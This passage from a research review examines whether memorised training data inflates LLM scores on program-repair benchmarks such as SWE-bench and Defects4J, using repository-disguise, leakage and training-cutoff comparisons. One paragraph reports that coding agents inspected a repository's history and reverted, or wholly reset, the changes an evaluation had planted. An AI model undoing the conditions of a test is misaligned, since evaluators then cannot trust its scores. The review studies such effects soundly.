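| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

Renaming alone caused most of the drop: 6.4 of 11.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 7.4 of 8.4 for GPT 5.1, and all 6.0 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models. Either they didn't depend on the original wording, or they recognised the issue anyway.

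Renaming alone rarely mattered in De Koning and colleagues' Java experiment, probably because their models received the faulty function directly, whereas an agent uses names to find it among hundreds of files. Names may also help models retrieve what they have memorised. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), models had to predict the output of known programs for new inputs, and they sometimes gave the output for the old, published input instead. This happened much less, and often not at all, when the researchers disguised the names.

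The agents also took more actions on the disguised repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 11 actions per task to 20, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 46 to 100. For both models, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, which includes moving around the project, searching it, reading files and running small experiments. That share is less informative if ordinary runs also consist mostly of exploration. Because DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 100 actions, some of its runs may have reached the limit of 250 before finishing, which would account for part of its drop.

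One Django task shows the extra work. Django automatically creates a method called `get_FOO_display()` for certain fields, and the bug is that this method overwrites a version the user has written. In the original project, the agent searched for the method's name under `django/db/models/` and quickly found the line responsible. In the disguised project, that folder was `storage_engine/object_models/` and the method was `render_FOO_label()`. The agent listed folders, searched source files and tests, read configuration files and built a small example. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions instead of 37. Since the issue text also used the new names, a search for the method should still have led to the right file. The agent seems to have been unable to use its knowledge of how Django is organised, and it was probably less confident that it had found the right place.

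Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points. This is consistent with leakage causing the drops, because it ran on the 300 tasks with the most leakage. But the difference in models could also explain the larger drop. Comparing its drop on those tasks with its drop on the other 200 would have been a much better test.

### The same disguise on fresh issues

To check for brittleness, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that Badertdinov and colleagues collected automatically. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of 110 issues (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the repairs harder.

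The number of actions is better evidence for this than the repair rate. It rose by 8% on the fresh issues, from 15.8 to 17.1, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If the new names were confusing the agent, they should have slowed it about equally on both benchmarks. The model seems to have had prior knowledge of the SWE-bench projects that the rewriting made useless, and much less such knowledge of the projects behind the fresh issues. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sets of projects may differ in size and the agent was already exploring more on the fresh ones.

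GPT-5.4-mini's repair rates can now be used to split the gap between the old and new benchmarks into two parts:

46.8 − 17.3 = (46.8 − 35.6) + (35.6 − 17.3)

29.5 = 11.2 + 18.3

The disguise removes 11.2 points, or 38% of the gap. The other 18.3 points may come from harder issues, differences in the tests, or memorisation that still helps despite the disguise. A model could match the Django issue above by its meaning and reproduce the developers' fix from training, even though the method has been renamed.

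As with the Java rewrites, the effect of contamination could therefore be larger or smaller than 11.2 points. The argument for ignoring any difficulty that the disguise added is that the two scores on fresh issues were identical.

### Could 110 issues have shown a drop?

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successful repairs (11.2 of 46.8) after the repositories were rewritten. If that loss had nothing to do with memory and the model lost the same share of its repairs everywhere, its score on the fresh issues should have fallen by about 4 points, from 19 solved issues to 14 or 15.

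A loss that small is very hard to detect, because only the issues that the model solved in one condition but not the other help show a difference. Even if the model had lost exactly five issues under the disguise and gained none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

The control still makes a proportional loss less likely, without ruling it out. If ten issues changed outcome between the two runs, and the disguise really made the model fix 4.5 fewer issues on average, the model would do equally well or better under the disguise about 11% of the time. The published results don't include how many issues changed outcome. They also seem to come from single runs, although the researchers describe averaging over three differently disguised versions. Every score for the disguised SWE-bench Verified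 tasks is a whole number of tasks out of 500 or 300, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averages of three runs.

The importance of a small undetected loss on fresh issues depends on how one corrects for it. If the true loss was 4 points and the added difficulty lowers the repair rate by the same number of points everywhere, memory and familiarity would account for about 7 of the 11.2 points. If the added difficulty instead removes the same share of repairs everywhere, they would account for none. The 19 issues that the model solved may also have been unusually easy, with descriptions that pointed straight to the fault, so disguising the code would have made them little harder to solve.

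The control covers only GPT-5.4-mini, and models differ greatly in how much code they have memorized. In *E2E-SWE*, the overlap between a model's code and the original project reached 98% for Claude Fable 5 but never went above 23% for GPT-5.5. A disguise could therefore affect these two models very differently.

### Other ways of altering a repository

Two other studies help show how much a rewrite can hurt an agent's performance for reasons unrelated to memory. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. They ran each agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, so chance variation between runs is much less of a problem than in most of this work. Each version combined three randomly chosen changes from a list of 14, such as swapping the branches of an `if` or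 adding code that never runs. These changes targeted about 7% of the lines in a typical task.

The effects were small. Across two agents, four models and two benchmarks, the average repair rate fell in 13 of 16 combinations, but only six of the falls were statistically significant. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and three issues accounted for about two thirds of it. On average, the repair rate fell by 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. If lost memory were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall on SWE-bench Verified, since it has been public for longer and models recall more of it.

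But Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables and kept the names of files, classes and functions, so their changes probably did little to stop models from recalling the code. Their results are close to those of SchrodingerRepo's Levels 3 and 4, which lowered scores by between 0.8 and 3.4 points. Together, the two studies suggest that changes to the form of the code lower agents' scores by a few points at most. Neither study shows how much of the larger drop from renaming would also occur in a model that had never seen the project.

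Mahmud and colleagues also found that agents can detect and undo the changes made to disguise a project. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 looked at the project's history, found that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and reverted it before making its repair. The researchers had to limit how much misleading code they added, because agents often reset the whole project when there was too much.

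*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger fall. Averaged over eight models, the repair rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16% of its successful repairs and GPT-4.1 lost 53%. However, the changes are designed to make the tasks harder. They route imports through a chain of four extra files, move constants into separate data files, and rename the file that needs the repair while placing convincing fakes nearby. The agents opened an average of 13.2 files per task instead of 4.8, and a programmer new to the project would also have to read more. Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a weakness in reasoning across files, but they have no fresh issues for comparison. The study mainly shows that rewriting a project can make it much harder to repair without changing its behaviour.

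*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) alters the request instead of the code. It turns formal GitHub issues into the kind of message a developer would type to a chat assistant. SchrodingerRepo's Level 1 tries to keep all the information in the issue, whereas a realistic message may leave some out, so a lower score on such messages wouldn't be a sign that the model had relied on memorization.

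### Knowing a project and remembering a fix

Even if the disguise adds no difficulty, the 11.2 points could come from lost memory of particular fixes or from lost familiarity with the projects, since renaming disrupts both. In principle, three measurements would separate them:

- Drop on old issues from well-known projects = lost memory of fixes + lost familiarity + added difficulty
- Drop on new issues from well-known projects = lost familiarity + added difficulty
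- Drop on new issues from little-known projects = added difficulty

Chen and colleagues measured the first drop. They came close to measuring the third with their fresh issues, because most SWE-rebench projects are less famous than Django. They did not measure the second, but researchers could do so by disguising the SWE-bench projects and testing agents on issues filed there after a model's release.

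There is some indirect evidence that familiarity with a project matters. Within the fresh issues, the disguise added more work in widely used, long-established projects. GPT-5.4-mini can't have memorised those fixes, so the disguise probably kept it from using what it knew about the projects. The disguise also lowered average scores on 144 questions about how three other projects work, from 70.4 to 65.7 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 73.0 to 72.4 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Answering these questions doesn't involve writing a bug fix, so memorised fixes are unlikely to explain the drops, though the disguise could also have made the questions harder.

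Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) show in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* how knowledge of a library can replace reading it. They asked models to update code for four invented libraries without seeing any files, and none succeeded in 154 trials. When the prompt contained the rules and the source code, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. They also used a real library, Pydantic, but changed its names and again showed the models no files. In 66 of 70 trials across seven models, the same 24 of 79 tests passed. The models had evidently learned much the same things about Pydantic, and the new names made the same parts of that knowledge useless.

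In a disguised project, by contrast, the agent can still read the code. Losing familiarity should therefore slow the agent down more often than it prevents a repair, which fits the large increase in actions and the smaller fall in repair rates. Even in famous projects, models don't know everything in advance. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 528 questions about ten of the SWE-bench projects. Access to the code raised the models' average score by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

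The best direct evidence that models remember fixes comes from a test by Liang and colleagues, who removed functions and had models rewrite them. They compared each answer with the function before and after the developers' fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers overlapped a few percentage points more with the fixed version than with the faulty one, and the difference was generally smaller for OpenAI's models. On newer issues from the same projects, most models' answers were closer to the faulty version, as expected from models that knew only the old code. The models therefore seem to remember something of the older fixes, although the difference is small compared with their overall overlap with the fixed functions.

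Remembered fixes make a score misleading, because the next bug in the same project won't have a published answer. Whether familiarity with a project also makes the score misleading depends on who will use the model. Someone who wants help with Django benefits from a model's familiarity with Django, so a score that includes it is a fair guide to how well the model will do. The same score is too high for a company whose private code no model has seen, even if the model has never memorised a fix. Benchmarks that draw on many lesser-known projects, as SWE-rebench does, will give lower scores simply because models are less familiar with those projects.

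## Comparing exposed and unexposed models and bugs

The rewriting studies changed the code but not the model's training data. Other studies kept the task the same and varied whether the model had seen the answer. They trained models on known data, compared leaked and clean items within one benchmark, or compared problems from before and after a model's training cutoff. These studies show that exposure can raise scores by about 1 point to more than 20, depending on the task and the amount of exposure. But almost all of them tested models on writing code or answering questions. Only one included a repair task, and its score consists largely of programs that needed no repair.

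### Models before and after training on known code

De Koning proposed comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on the benchmark, but this is expensive because it requires training a large model twice. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper approximation in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. The developers of the open model Olmo-3-32B had published its training data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Meeus and colleagues compared copies from before and after the second stage, called midtraining, using functions from the midtraining data.

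Each model received a function's first line and some of the code before it, and had to write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. They counted as equivalent if they behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs. A function counted as functionally memorised if the exposed model wrote an equivalent version whose code clearly differed from the original, and the unexposed model's version was not equivalent. In one example, the original function had fixed values for particular cities. The exposed model wrote the same logic with a different structure, while the unexposed model wrote something unrelated.

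By this measure, the exposed model had memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the programming language and dataset. The smaller 7B version had memorised between 0.7% and 2.8%.

The net gain from exposure is somewhat lower, because this measure leaves out functions that only the unexposed model reproduced. On rewritten Python code, for example, the exposed model copied 1.6% of functions nearly word for word and the unexposed model copied 1.2%. The exposed model alone copied 0.5%, so the unexposed model alone must have copied about 0.1%, and the net gain is 0.4 percentage points.

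A more serious weakness is that the exposed model also trained on a lot of other material, which may have made it better at programming in general. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the "unexposed" model had already seen some of the code in the earlier training data.

These percentages don't translate into repair rates, since a repair prompt already contains most of the function. But text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that Meeus and colleagues' execution tests flagged, which weakens one argument against memorisation in repair. In RepairBench, exact matches with the developers' fixes barely fell between Defects4J and GitBug-Java, which suggested a difference in bugs or tests more than memorisation. If models often reproduce remembered logic in different code, however, memorisation could also inflate the number of patches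 that pass the tests without matching the reference fix. This is more plausible for long fixes than for one-line fixes, which leave little room for variation.

### How much exposure it takes

Repetition seems to strongly affect whether a model reproduces a function. In the Python data, functions that the exposed Olmo model reproduced only in behaviour averaged 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce.

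Hubble, a set of language models built for studying memorisation, gives cleaner evidence, although its tests are question answering, not code. Its developers trained one model on data with benchmark items inserted a known number of times, and an otherwise identical model without them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) re-analyses the results and reports that accuracy rose by 1.1 points for items inserted once, about 21 points for those inserted 16 times and 40 points for those inserted 256 times. If repair is similar, models may gain almost nothing from seeing a bug's fix once in training, but could gain a lot on a famous Defects4J bug whose fix appears dozens of times.

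Zhang and Stadie also trained two copies of one Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents were the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Seeing the outcomes helped about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. This fits the earlier point that having seen a fix helps a model only where it would otherwise have failed.

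The same design would work for program repair. One copy of a model would train on pages that show both a bug and its fix, and the other on the same pages with the fix removed. Because both copies would have seen the project, the difference in their repair rates would measure the effect of remembering the fix. SchrodingerRepo's disguise could not separate that effect from familiarity with the project.

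### Seeing the bug and the fix together

A model's training data may include a fix as ordinary code in a later version of a library, or next to the bug it repairs. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested a similar distinction on code generation, translation between programming languages, and summarisation. They compared exposure to the input alone, the output alone, both in separate places, and both as a pair.

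They first trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch, with and without the test items. After the usual task-specific training on up to 100,000 further examples, none of the four kinds of exposure made a significant difference. Without that extra training, exposure raised GPT-2's scores considerably, by 14% to 85% on one measure of code generation. But these gains are relative, and the starting scores were probably very low, since GPT-2 scored only 1 to 2 out of 100 on this measure even after the extra training.

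Retraining large models would have cost too much, so Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA 33B and StarCoder on 100 items per task from the models' known training data and on control versions made by renaming things in those items. Exposure raised scores only when the models had seen the items as pairs, and the gain for code generation was 6% to 22%. StarCoder, for example, scored 27.9 on Java items it had seen as pairs and 25.4 on the renamed versions.

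This evidence is weaker than it seems, for several reasons:

- Renamed copies are an imperfect control, as the Java rewriting studies showed. In the tests of exposure to the output alone, the original items scored up to 9% lower than the renamed ones, so renaming or chance can shift scores by more than the smallest gains from paired exposure.
- The significance tests compare five runs on the same 100 items. They account for variation between runs but not for the choice of items.
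- The scores measure how closely the output resembles the reference, not whether the code works. A model that recalls the original wording does well on such a measure even if its code is no better.
- For the large models, the separate and paired conditions used different tasks, so the comparison between those two is not direct.

If the finding carries over to repair, the copies in Defects4J that put each bug next to its fix would inflate scores much more than ordinary later versions of the library. But Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of effect from partial exposure to how much inputs and outputs differ in the tasks they studied. In program repair, the two are nearly identical, often differing by only a line or two. A model that has seen only the fixed function could easily recognise the faulty one as a version of it, so seeing the fix alone may help much more in repair than it did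 in those tasks.

### Leaked and clean items in one benchmark

When a model's training data is public, researchers can look up which benchmark items it contains and compare the model's scores on those items with its scores on the rest. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) did this lookup for 83 software engineering benchmarks in *LessLeak-Bench*, using StarCoder's training data. Campos and colleagues cited their leakage estimates for Defects4J and BugsInPy.

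They first broke each text into pairs of neighbouring tokens. For two texts with sets of pairs *A* and *B*, the Jaccard similarity is the number of pairs that they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A fast approximate method flagged benchmark items with a similarity of at least 0.7 to some training file. Two people then judged each flagged match, and a third settled disagreements. Fewer than a third of the matches were real duplicates. The table gives the results for the main repair benchmarks.

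| Benchmark | Items checked | Leaked items | Share leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| BugsInPy | 501 | 55 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | about 2,520 | 220 | 8.7% |
| Defects4J 2.0 | 483 | 2 | 0.41% |
| ConDefects | about 2,860 | 8 | 0.3% |
| GitBug-Java | 199 | 0 | 0% |

QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms that each have a bug in one line, leaked completely because StarCoder's training data included a copy of its repository. GitBug-Java had no leakage, which is unsurprising because the training data ends in 2022 and the fixes are from 2023. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overlap with SWE-bench to GitHub issues in the training data, so some matches may show only that the data included the issue, not the fix.

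The 0.41% leakage rate for Defects4J is probably much too low. The 483 items match the number of single-function bugs in the benchmark, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues compared single functions with whole training files. Suppose a function has 60 distinct token pairs and appears unchanged in a file with 1,500. The similarity is 60/1,500, or 0.04, so the method would miss an exact copy. A function would have to make up about 70% of its file to count as a match. QuixBugs programs do, because each is a short function in its own file, but most functions in large Java libraries don't. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic step may miss leaked items. Comparing functions with whole files would also explain why the rate is so low when Ramos and colleagues found 80% of Defects4J's projects in The Stack, the source of StarCoder's training data.

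Zhou and colleagues compared scores on leaked and clean problems only for APPS, a benchmark that tests code generation rather than bug repair. StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the clean ones. The leaked score is 4.9 times the clean score, though the difference is only 3.5 percentage points.

This result also depends on very few problems. The success rates for one, two and three attempts (4.4%, 8.9% and 13.3%) fit a group of 45 leaked problems in which the model solved six, each in one of three attempts. They would also fit 12 solved out of 90. At its success rate on clean problems, the model would solve about one of the 45 on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

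Leaked problems may be easier, though. People copy well-known exercises into their repositories more often than obscure ones, and many more people can publish a solution to an easy problem than to a hard one. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the APPS leakage to repositories of solutions from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, so a different mix of difficulty could produce a gap of this size without any memorisation. The detection method also skews the leaked set towards short, self-contained programs, which it finds more readily than long ones. Popularity has a separate effect, because a model that has seen hundreds of variants of a classic exercise may solve it through practice, even if it never saw that exact version.

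Comparing leaked and clean problems of the same difficulty would remove part of this bias. Also testing a similarly capable model that had seen neither group would be better still. If that model also did better on the "leaked" problems, they are easier, and only the amount by which StarCoder's advantage on them exceeded the second model's would count as contamination. BugsInPy would allow the same test for repair. But with only 55 leaked bugs, the margin of error on their repair rate alone would be about 12 points, assuming a rate of around 30%.

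Even sorting items into leaked and clean groups is difficult without access to the training data. Zhou and colleagues tried to identify leaked items by StarCoder's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. In a set that was half leaked and half clean, only 40% to 50% of the items with the lowest perplexity had leaked, which is no better than guessing.

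### Before and after the training cutoff

If each item has a date, researchers can compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the usual source for this comparison, contains 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Some models did much worse on the later problems. The base version of DeepSeek's 33B coding model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode problems also fell around its cutoff in autumn 2023.

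Each monthly figure is based on about 18 LeetCode problems, but harder problems are unlikely to explain a drop this large, because other models didn't have one. GPT-4-Turbo's cutoff was April 2023, so all the problems were new to it, and its scores didn't change drastically over the same months.

DeepSeek and GPT-4o also showed little change on problems from AtCoder, another contest site. Training data may contain far fewer copies of AtCoder solutions. If so, an item's date alone is a poor guide to whether a model has seen it.

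In LiveCodeBench's self-repair task, a model that writes a faulty program receives the error message or a failing test and has one chance to fix it. Jain and colleagues found the same drop for DeepSeek on this task, but the result adds little separate evidence about repair, because the self-repair score also counts programs that were right the first time. On medium-difficulty problems, GPT-4-Turbo scored 24.5% before repair and 36.9% after it, so about two thirds of its final score came from programs that needed no repair. A model that writes fewer correct programs for problems released after its cutoff will therefore get a lower self-repair score, even if it repairs faulty programs just as well.

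A better measure would be the share of failed programs that the model then fixes:

(self-repair score − first-attempt score) / (1 − first-attempt score)

For GPT-4-Turbo on these problems, this share is 12.4/75.5, or about 16%. Comparing it before and after the cutoff would measure repair better, but it still wouldn't measure the effect of memorized bug fixes. The bugs here are the model's own new mistakes, so it could have memorized a solution to the problem but not a published fix for the bug.

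### Why a fall after the cutoff isn't enough

Scores can fall on problems newer than a model's training cutoff even without contamination, because newer problems may be harder and the model knows less about recent topics and software. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes all became known after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions.

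They also prove that no amount of this kind of data can settle whether contamination occurred, because it never shows how the model would do on the older items without having seen them. Even equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out contamination, since the older items may have been harder.

Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same months supplies the missing information. Problem difficulty affects all the models, but each model's exposure ends at its own cutoff. Subtracting the change in a control model's score from the change in the tested model's score leaves:

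[R(tested, before) − R(tested, after)] − [R(control, before) − R(control, after)]

The control model may have seen all of the problems or none of them, but not just those from before the tested date. Its score should also change with difficulty in the same way as the tested model's. A very weak model solves almost nothing in any month, so its score can't fall when problems get harder. Using it as the control would make the tested model look contaminated.

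Zhang and Stadie applied this check to LiveCodeBench's code generation results. Their controls were models with cutoffs in 2025, which could have seen the problems on both sides of each date. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score fell, relative to the controls, between problems from up to 160 days before each date and problems from up to 160 days after it.

| Model (cutoff) | Oct 2023 | Apr 2024 | May 2024 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2024 | Dec 2024 |
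|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Oct 2023) | 9.0 | −5.0 | −4.8 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Apr 2024) | 1.7 | 9.5 | 6.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 | 12.8 |

Each model had a significant fall only at its own cutoff. This is much better evidence of contamination than just a fall after the cutoff, since harder problems should have affected both models at the same dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall of 12.8 is the larger of the two, but it is very uncertain because few problems date from after December 2024.

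The size of the effect is less certain. The 9-point estimate may be too low for older problems, because solutions to contest problems take time to spread and models have probably seen fewer copies of solutions to problems from just before the cutoff. The estimate could also be too high. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with the two Qwen models, the same kind of comparison gave about twice the true effect, partly because training on the answers had made the exposed model worse at later questions.

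### Studies that found no fall

Some studies found no drop in scores after the training cutoff, and these are also hard to interpret. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (Cao, Zhang and Cheung, 2024) tested models on completing the last statement of Python functions written between 2018 and 2023. StarCoder's first-attempt score was 30.7% on functions from 2018 and 34.1% on those from 2023, which were written after its training data ended. Several other models also did at least as well on the newest code.

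Cao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants wrote much of the code from 2023, which would make it easier for similar models to predict. But the source of the code also changed. The older functions came from The Stack, while the newer ones came from popular GitHub repositories, those with more than 50 stars, whose code may be tidier. Each year's sample had 384 functions, so the margin of error on StarCoder's 3.4-point rise is about 6.6 points either way. Completing one statement also gives a model much less opportunity to benefit from memory than repairing a bug does.

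The fall after the cutoff can also disappear even when models have seen the solutions. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite the statements of 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still applied. The original problems showed a clear fall after the cutoff for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the rewritten ones didn't. The models may have needed the familiar wording to recall a solution. In SchrodingerRepo, by contrast, rewording the issue made no difference to two of the three models tested, perhaps because an agent can also recognise a problem from the code.

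Comparing models with different training cutoffs would be more useful for real bug fixes than for contest problems, and SWE-rebench's dated tasks make this possible. The comparison of two DeepSeek releases on those tasks was a rough version of this check. A proper test would need more tasks than a typical monthly batch provides. If the tested model and the control disagree on 30% of tasks, 100 tasks on each side of the cutoff give a margin of error of about 15 points. Detecting a 9-point effect, the size found for code generation, would take nearly 300 tasks on each side.

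## Whether the new bugs are harder

Exposure to old fixes doesn't clearly explain the whole gap. After SchrodingerRepo disguised the SWE-bench Verified projects, GPT-5.4-mini's repair rate on them was still 18.3 points higher than on fresh issues. The simplest explanation for the remaining gap is that the new bugs are harder.

It is hard to test whether the new bugs are harder, because researchers often infer difficulty from the scores themselves. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026), for example, introduces MegaBugFix, a large set of artificial bugs. Open models did consistently worse on it than on three established benchmarks, and the paper concludes that its bugs are more difficult. But one of the three, QuixBugs, had leaked completely into StarCoder's training data, so exposure to the older benchmarks could also explain the gap. A fair test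 needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models' scores, or a repair tool that could not have been trained on any of the fixes.

### What makes a bug hard for a model

Larger fixes are harder, though difficulty does not rise steadily with size. In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) studied 640 faulty C++ programs from the contest site AtCoder, each paired with a correct program by the same contestant. They collected the programs in October 2025 and left out fixes of more than five lines. Models are unlikely to have memorised these fixes, since each corrects an individual contestant's mistake.

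Two repair systems, ChatRepair and CodeCorrector, each ran with three inexpensive models and were given the locations of the faulty lines. A bug counted as repaired if any of the six combinations produced a patch that passed the tests.

| Shape of the fix | Bugs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 251 | 78.5% |
| Several lines in one place | 226 | 50.0% |
| Single lines in several places | 67 | 58.2% |
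| Several places, at least one with several lines | 96 | 50.0% |

One-line fixes were clearly easier than the rest, but the differences among the other three groups were not statistically significant. Fixes that needed only one kind of edit to the syntax tree (inserting, deleting, relabelling or moving code) were also easier than those that needed all four, with repair rates of 75.2% and 38.6%.

Fixes in real projects are much larger, and the decline is steeper there. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* breaks down the results of the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the size of the developers' fix. The agent solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. It solved under 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none of those whose fix changed seven or more files.

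Finding the fault is a separate difficulty. When Liu and colleagues stopped telling the systems where the fault was, the number of bugs repaired with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 295 to 112 for CodeCorrector and from 292 to 205 for ChatRepair. The bugs were the same, so part of a bug's apparent difficulty comes from the prompt, and it also depends on the model. Of 211 bugs of medium difficulty, GPT-5 repaired 175 before the researchers raised its reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 75 with its reasoning mode off.

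A clear bug report helps an agent find the fault. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 SWE-bench Verified tasks that leading agents consistently solved even though the models had probably not seen the fixes. In 35 of them, the issue text described a specific case that triggered the bug, and in 21 it hinted at the solution. The paper also examined 30 tasks that the agents consistently failed even though the models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of these, the agents had looked in the wrong place.

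Measures of the code itself are less reliable. Cyclomatic complexity, the most common, counts the independent paths through a function, which is usually the number of decision points plus one. The faulty function in Csv-6 has one loop and so a complexity of 2. *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair* (2026), which covers code for designing hardware, found that the number of possible solutions to a task captured difficulty that cyclomatic complexity missed, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). The same type of bug also had very different repair rates in different test suites, so a benchmark's mix of bug types isn't enough to predict its score.

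### The size of the fixes in each benchmark

The table gives median sizes for the developers' fixes. A place is an unbroken run of changed lines.

| Benchmark | Fixes | Lines changed | Places | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GitBug-Java | 199 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,319 | 24 | 3 | 2 |

Differences in counting explain much of why GitBug-Java's fixes look almost three times as long as those in Defects4J. Sobreira and colleagues, who measured Defects4J, counted a modified line once, whereas Silva and colleagues, who measured GitBug-Java, counted it twice, as one line removed and one added. Counting modified lines twice would put the Defects4J median between 4 and 8. Silva and colleagues also give GitBug-Java's median as 9 in one place and 11 in another. The maintainers of Defects4J cut unrelated changes out of its fixes, while GitBug-Java keeps the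 developers' commits whole, so some of its extra lines may be unrelated to the bug.

GitBug-Java has more very large fixes than Defects4J. Its longest fix changes 576 lines, compared with 54 in Defects4J. But RepairBench used only bugs confined to a single function, which excludes most of these large fixes. In both benchmarks, the typical fix changes two places in one file.

Fix size therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the drop in RepairBench, where the average pass rate was about two fifths lower on GitBug-Java than on Defects4J. In the AtCoder study, the repair rate was about a third lower for larger fixes than for one-line fixes. If the same ratio held in Java, even a complete change from one-line fixes to larger ones would produce a slightly smaller drop than the one in RepairBench, and the two benchmarks differ far less than that in fix size. The gap could be larger for a single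 model, however, because the AtCoder study counted a bug as repaired if any of six combinations succeeded, which hides many individual failures.

For SWE-bench Verified, the best available measure of difficulty is how long reviewers thought a human developer would need to fix each bug. They expected 194 of the 500 tasks to take less than 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and 3 more than four hours.

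The SWE-bench-Live results by fix size nevertheless limit how much size can explain in Python. If OpenHands did equally well on fixes of a given size in both benchmarks, its score on SWE-bench Verified could not exceed 48%, its rate for the smallest fixes on SWE-bench-Live. To reach its actual score of 43.20%, nearly all the SWE-bench Verified fixes would have to be about that small. That is unlikely, because reviewers expected 306 of the tasks to take more than 15 minutes. Fix size probably explains a good part of the 24-point gap between the two benchmarks, but something else must contribute, such as clearer issue texts, fairer tests or prior exposure.

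Judging by project size, the SWE-bench-Live tasks from projects outside SWE-bench should be easier. Their codebases averaged 68,000 lines, compared with 223,000 for tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench, and the agent generally did worse in larger projects. Yet it solved 18.89% of the tasks from outside projects and 22.96% of the others. That difference could be chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points either way. The agent's repair rate also showed no clear trend across issues filed between early 2024 and early 2025, so the newer ones don't seem to have been harder.

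### Repair tools that predate language models

Older repair tools provide a control that doesn't require measuring difficulty. In the largest experiment of this kind, Durieux, Madeiral and colleagues (2019) ran 11 tools on 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks for *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*. Some tools copy statements from elsewhere in the program, while others delete code, swap operators or work out what value a condition should have had. None is a language model trained on a large body of public code, so none could have memorised the fixes as such a model can.

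| Benchmark | Bugs | Patched by at least one tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30.0% | 4.3% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 20.9% | 1.2% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 14.9% | 65.0% |
| Bears | 251 | 10.0% | 52.6% |

A bug counts as patched here if at least one tool made all its tests pass. The tools patched 47.3% of the Defects4J bugs, more than three times their rate on Bugs.jar and almost five times their rate on Bears. All three benchmarks consist of bugs from real open-source projects. Durieux and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between Defects4J and the other four benchmarks for every tool. Not every tool did best on Defects4J, though. Cardumen, for example, patched 4% of the Defects4J bugs and 5% of the Bears bugs.

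Durieux and colleagues call this benchmark overfitting, by which they mean that a tool does significantly better on one benchmark than on others. Almost every Java repair tool of the time had been evaluated on Defects4J, often on nothing else. They offer three possible reasons for the advantage:

- Developers had debugged and tuned their tools on Defects4J, so the tools ran more smoothly there.
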